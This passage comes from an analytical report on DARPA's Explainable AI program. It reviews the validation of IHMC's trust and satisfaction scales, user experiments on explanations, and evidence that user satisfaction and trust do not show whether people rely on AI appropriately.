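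*Measures for explainable AI* has none of these figures. It describes the team's own evaluations as small and targeted, and recommends psychometric research to establish validity. This description is fairer, but someone who reads only the journal version cannot see how thin the evidence was. The scale in this version has seven statements. It omits the one about judging when to trust the system and when not to, the statement closest to DARPA's idea of appropriate trust, although the text still lists trustworthiness among the attributes the scale covers.

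Other researchers use different versions too. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) describes a scale of seven items, while *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has eight, including the one about trust. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) also has eight but changes the wording. Totals from seven items are not comparable with totals from eight, and a change in wording can alter what an item measures.

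### Independent tests

The trust scale began with less evidence than the satisfaction scale and now has much more. In 2018 the team inferred its reliability and content validity from its resemblance to older questionnaires, without collecting data. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the failing chatbot said, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

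The scale clearly distinguished good systems from bad ones. On its five-point range, the good chatbot averaged 3.55 and the bad one 1.73, while the good car averaged 3.14 and the bad one 1.65. Whether the system worked well accounted for about half of the variation in scores. The researchers also ran a confirmatory factor analysis to check whether a single attitude could explain the answers to all eight statements. The single-attitude model fit well overall (a comparative fit index of 0.986, where 1 is perfect) and mostly well for each of the four videos separately. Alpha was 0.95, but this is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers pooled answers about good and bad systems, and the large difference between those systems makes scores on all the statements rise and fall together.

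This is strong evidence that the scale measures trust, but the test was easy. The participants watched AI systems rather than using them, received no explanations, and saw obvious failures. An intelligence analyst, by contrast, has to decide how far to trust a system that is right most of the time. The scale also correlated at 0.93 with the trust items of an older questionnaire by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues, so it may add little to what researchers already had.

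Scharowski and colleagues found that trust and distrust behaved as two separate attitudes in the Jian questionnaire, and a person can hold both at once toward different tasks. The IHMC scale gives only one score, so a low score could come from an operator who has learned to distrust the drone over snow or from one who has no basis for an opinion yet. Hoffman and colleagues had written that any trust measure for XAI must be sensitive to distrust, and their scale does not meet that standard. When the Basel-led group presented its work at a conference in June 2025, as *To Trust or Distrust AI*, it described the study as a test of the Jian questionnaire, the one researchers use most.

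No one seems to have published a comparable factor analysis of the satisfaction scale. *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, a later experiment with the eight-item version, reports an alpha of 0.91. This shows that people answer the statements consistently, but they would also do so if all eight measured how much they liked the system in general. Evidence accumulates slowly because few researchers use the same instruments. Of 73 papers in the review *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, 19 used an evaluation framework that at least one of the others also used, and only four used the satisfaction scale.

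Satisfaction ratings of any kind may also be unable to detect an empty explanation. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), 96 people rated an AI agent after receiving no explanations, placebo explanations or explanations they could act on. Neither their satisfaction with the agent (p = 0.851) nor their ratings of its explanations (p = 0.213) differed significantly between the groups. The researchers used three statements of their own for each rating, so the study did not test the IHMC scale. But with about 30 people in each group, they would very probably have detected a difference as large as the one IHMC reported from eight volunteers.

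### Measures and metrics

None of these instruments has a passing score. Hoffman and colleagues distinguished a measure, which is a scale, from a metric, which is a threshold on that scale for deciding what is good enough. The same measure can require different metrics for different work. In their example, a surgeon who succeeds in fewer than 90% of carpal tunnel operations may be in trouble, while a 90% success rate would be remarkable for a spinal surgeon. In 2018 they wrote that they had discussed measurement and not metrics, despite the paper's title, *Metrics for Explainable AI*. The journal version replaced "Metrics" with "Measures" in the title.

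The team held that "metrics come from policy", meaning that someone responsible for the work has to set them. A completeness score of 50% on cruise control may be enough for a driver who knows how to disengage it, but not for a mechanic who has to repair it. A threshold can also hide how serious the errors are. In 2023 the team raised the possibility that when a person and an AI together get 95% of cases right, the remaining errors are the ones with the worst consequences.

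## What experiments with users found

Mueller and graduate students at Michigan Tech ran experiments on undergraduates to test some of the steps by which the team assumed good explanations lead to better performance. They tried explanations from a simulated medical AI, explanations that users wrote for one another, and tutorials on an AI system's limits.

### Explaining a wrong diagnosis

Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, asked 80 students to play a patient with abdominal pain, diarrhea, fatigue and aching joints. A simulated AI system called MediBot diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause, and recommended a diet, which did not work. After the fourth of six simulated weeks, MediBot changed its diagnosis to celiac disease, which was correct. The students did crosswords between the simulated weeks, and the session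 took about 20 minutes.

One group received no explanations. Another began with a global explanation, which described how MediBot looks for the most likely disease and showed a case where its first answer had been wrong. The third received a local explanation every week, consisting of a bar chart of how likely each disease was and a few sentences of reasoning. After each week, the students rated their satisfaction, their trust, and how accurate, sufficient, useful and complete they found MediBot's information, on scales from 1 to 21.

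The local explanations mattered most when the diagnosis was changing, when they mostly prevented the fall in ratings that the other groups showed. The global explanation made no difference to the weekly ratings, although it included a warning to students about this situation. The evidence is weakest for trust, the only one of the six ratings for which the effect of explanations did not vary significantly from week to week (p = 0.50).

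At the end, the students rated how well they understood MediBot. On the two statements where the groups differed, the global and local explanations both did better than no explanation, but did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.83 and p = 0.90). These comparisons do not support Alam and Mueller's conclusion that the global explanation had given students a better overall understanding than the local ones. Mueller and colleagues drew a similar contrast in their design principles.

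In a second experiment, with 113 students, MediBot's suspected diagnosis changed from infection with the parasite Giardia to irritable bowel syndrome and finally to celiac disease. One group received no explanations, a second received written reasons, a third received those reasons with charts, and a fourth received them with examples of earlier patients. In the middle weeks, when MediBot was noticeably wrong, the charts and examples raised ratings of satisfaction, sufficiency, completeness and accuracy above those in the other two groups. They raised trust only in comparison with the group without explanations. Written reasons alone did not raise ratings above those of the group without explanations. Once MediBot reached the correct diagnosis, the four groups' ratings no longer differed.

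These results help a designer decide when to explain and in what form, but they do not show that explanations made trust more appropriate. Ratings held up in the weeks when MediBot was treating the wrong disease. Alam and Mueller considered this a benefit, because MediBot had made the best diagnosis its information allowed and real patients might abandon it then. But a good chart might also keep patients loyal to a bad system, and the experiments did not include one.

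The experiments also did not test what students actually understood. People tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Mueller and colleagues cited this error when they warned that more explanation may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving understanding.

It is not certain that the award paid for these two experiments, although Alam and Mueller both helped write the team's design principles.

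### Explanations by other users

The award paid for work on a website where users explain an AI system to one another. Mamun, Hoffman and Mueller (2021), in *Collaborative Explainable AI*, acknowledged DARPA funding under the team's agreement number. They started from the team's view that users explain systems to themselves, and observed that these explanations are often lost because nobody shares them. The site resembles Stack Exchange, where programmers answer one another's questions. Users pick a prompt, such as "How can it fool me?", and write what they have noticed.

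Mamun (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Online Human Collaboration in Explanation of AI Systems*, tried the site with an image classifier that labels pictures of tools. Some of the pictures had been altered, for example by adding a blue frame or converting them to sketches. Relative novices wrote the explanations. One noticed that the classifier tended to mistake tools for plants when a frame cut into the picture. Most entries described what the classifier did, often to report a surprise or warn others of a mistake, and few explained why it did so.

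In the first experiment, 69 students answered ten multiple-choice questions about how the classifier would handle certain tools under certain conditions. Some could consult the explanations, and the others could browse a database of the classifier's actual results. Those with the explanations got 65% right, compared with 54% for those with the database (p = 0.03), and both groups took about the same time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 21 percentage points, so the benefit could be trivial or large.

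Students with the explanations also said they had guessed more often, on 14% of questions compared with 5% for the other group. Excluding guesses, they scored 73% and the other group 55%. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the explanations, because people are likely to guess on the questions they find hardest. Mamun had also made sure that both sources contained every answer, whereas a real user may have a question that nobody has written about.

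In the second experiment, 43 other students saw material from both sources and rated it from 1 to 7. They rated the user-written explanations modestly higher for satisfaction, sufficiency, completeness and trust (Cohen's d between 0.32 and 0.40). Mamun, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Satisfaction in and Understanding of a Collaborative Explainable AI (Cxai) System*, concluded that such explanations improve both understanding and satisfaction. Mamun's thesis supports both claims, but because different students supplied the ratings and the test scores, it cannot show whether the more satisfied students knew more.

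### Tutorials on an AI system's limits

In *Non-algorithms for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) list the collaborative site among the methods they developed, along with the "Cognitive Tutorial", a lesson on how an AI system behaves and where it fails. *Explicit Rule Learning* (Linja, 2023) describes a version of the tutorial that Linja developed under Mueller's supervision and tested in five studies after DARPA's program had ended.

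The learner first reads a card with a rule in plain words, such as "if there is fresh snow, the drone will probably drift". The card also has examples where the rule holds and where it fails, and an estimate of how often it holds. The learner then predicts what the system will do in practice cases and finds out after each one whether the prediction was right, and why.

In four of the studies, students learned to predict how a classifier would label handwritten digits. The fifth used Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, and Linja drew on problems that drivers had reported on social media, such as the car driving in the wrong lane. Each student received training on only some of the problems, and predicted the car's actions better on those.

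Asking people to predict what a system will do tests their mental model much better than asking them to rate their own understanding. The driving study compared training with no training, so it shows that teaching people about a system's faults helps them anticipate those faults. A plain list of the faults might have worked as well as the cards and practice. Mamun, Novak and Salwei have since proposed ways to use both tutorials and collaborative explanations with clinicians, patients and caregivers.

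| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Part of the chain tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alam and Mueller, first | 80 | Local, global or no explanation | From explanation to satisfaction, trust and self-rated understanding |
| Alam and Mueller, second | 113 | Reasons alone, with charts, with examples, or none | From explanation to satisfaction and trust |
| Mamun, first | 69 | User-written explanations or a database | From explanation to mental model |
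| Mamun, second | 43 | The same two sources | From explanation to satisfaction and trust |
| Linja, driving study | Michigan Tech students | Tutorial or no training | From instruction to mental model |

None of these experiments tested the final step, whether a person does a job better when using an AI system. Mamun called the question-answering scores a measure of performance, but the questions were about the classifier, and participants did not have to sort tools with it.

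The experiments also did little to validate the team's questionnaires. None of the five experiments in the table used the published IHMC scales, which have five response options. Alam, Mueller and Mamun took single attributes from the satisfaction scale and changed the response range to 21 or 7 points, and Linja measured trust with a questionnaire by Körber.

### The program's own evaluations

The engineering teams ran far more experiments than the psychologists did. For the first evaluations, in the fall of 2018, the teams followed a four-condition framework that the Naval Research Laboratory had prepared with IHMC's help. They presented their results the following winter, and two more rounds of evaluations followed in the second phase.

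DARPA abandoned its plan for common test problems in the second phase because it saw more value in trying many approaches on many kinds of problem. This was reasonable for a program meant to produce new techniques, but it removed the best chance of finding out which explanations work better.

Matt Turek, who took over the program from Gunning in 2019, reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that a total of 12,700 people took part in the experiments. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video. The other 10,800, about 85% of the total, worked alone, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Online workers are convenient for testing whether people can follow an explanation, but few of them have an intelligence analyst's training or reasons to care about a false alarm.

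Turek drew several lessons from the evaluations:

- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for users to need help.
- Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation could make users perform worse.
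- Measures could change over the course of use.

The third lesson seems to agree with the diagnosis experiments, but "helped" can have two opposite meanings. An explanation can help an analyst recognize and reject a false alarm. MediBot's explanations helped keep students satisfied with a system that was wrong. By appropriate trust, DARPA meant only the first kind of help.

Individual results show that whether an explanation appears to succeed depends heavily on what is measured. The Rutgers team, working with GE Healthcare, gave radiologists examples to explain how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung in chest images. Turek reported that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This is good evidence that they had a sound mental model of the algorithm, but it does not show whether their own diagnoses improved.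 Another team gave 22 people explanations of a system that detects pedestrians. Their trust and acceptance increased, but they became no better at predicting what the system would do. A developer who measured only trust would have judged the explanations a success, although with so few participants the study could easily have missed a real improvement in prediction.

Nobody can combine results from different teams into a ranking. If one team's explanations raise trust in a driving system by half a point and another's raise accuracy on image questions by ten percentage points, the difference might come from the explanations, the tasks, the participants or the measures. Comparisons within one team's experiment are more reliable because the task stays the same, but each team may have chosen a task that suited its explanations.

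For the program's final year, an evaluation team under Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory developed an "explanation scoring system" to score the design of user studies. It covered the task and its domain, the explanations and interface, the choice of users, the hypothesis, and how data were collected and analyzed. The system addressed weaknesses that IHMC's literature review had found in earlier experiments. A high score means that a study could give a trustworthy answer, not that the explanations worked, and two studies with high scores may still have measured different things.

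### Do satisfied users rely on AI correctly?

Experiments from the 1990s had already given researchers reason to doubt the link between attitudes and results. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, whose work Mueller and colleagues cited, found that an automated system's errors reduced people's trust even when the errors did not affect overall performance.

In 2020, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the link directly for explainable AI. They found that how much people trusted or preferred a system did not predict how well they made decisions with it. Results from a simpler task, predicting the AI's output, also did not carry over to real decisions. This second finding matters for Linja's tutorials and the Rutgers study because both relied on prediction. A user who can foresee an AI system's mistake still has to notice it when it happens and know a better answer.

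Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Such explanations increase trust without helping people judge when it is appropriate.

Large language models have made the problem more common, because they can produce a fluent explanation for nearly any answer. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give the user something to check.

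In the same year, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Such padding could easily raise scores on the IHMC satisfaction scale too, since users rate whether an explanation is sufficiently detailed and complete.

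Developers still have reason to measure satisfaction, because a patient who finds an explanation baffling may stop using a good system. But the evidence is against using satisfaction or trust as a substitute for measuring whether people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

### How much rigor is enough

In "Minimum necessary rigor" (2023), which Clancey lists among the team's publications, Klein, Hoffman and others argued that tests of people working with AI must be efficient as well as effective. A developer with a prototype cannot run a long series of large, complicated experiments, and Klein and his colleagues considered some of the usual constraints of laboratory research inappropriate for such tests.

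This advice is sensible for a developer who needs to know whether a prototype is usable. It is less useful for answering the questions that the program left open, which require a few controls that the team's own experiments lacked. For example, neither Alam and Mueller nor Mamun included deliberately poor explanations, which the literature review had found missing from earlier work.

The field has not settled on a standard method. Stumpf, Teso and Daly still listed standardized metrics among the field's needs in their report on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science. Participants at the seminar worked on experimental designs that other researchers could reuse.

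A direct test of the chain could be simple. Researchers could give drone operators good explanations, poor ones or none, and ask them to rate their satisfaction, predict several flights, and decide which flights to allow. The drone would have to go astray on some flights, so that trusting it every time would be a mistake. Because each operator would supply all three measures, the researchers could see whether the satisfied operators also made the right decisions. With 100 operators, a correlation of about 0.2 would be statistically significant.
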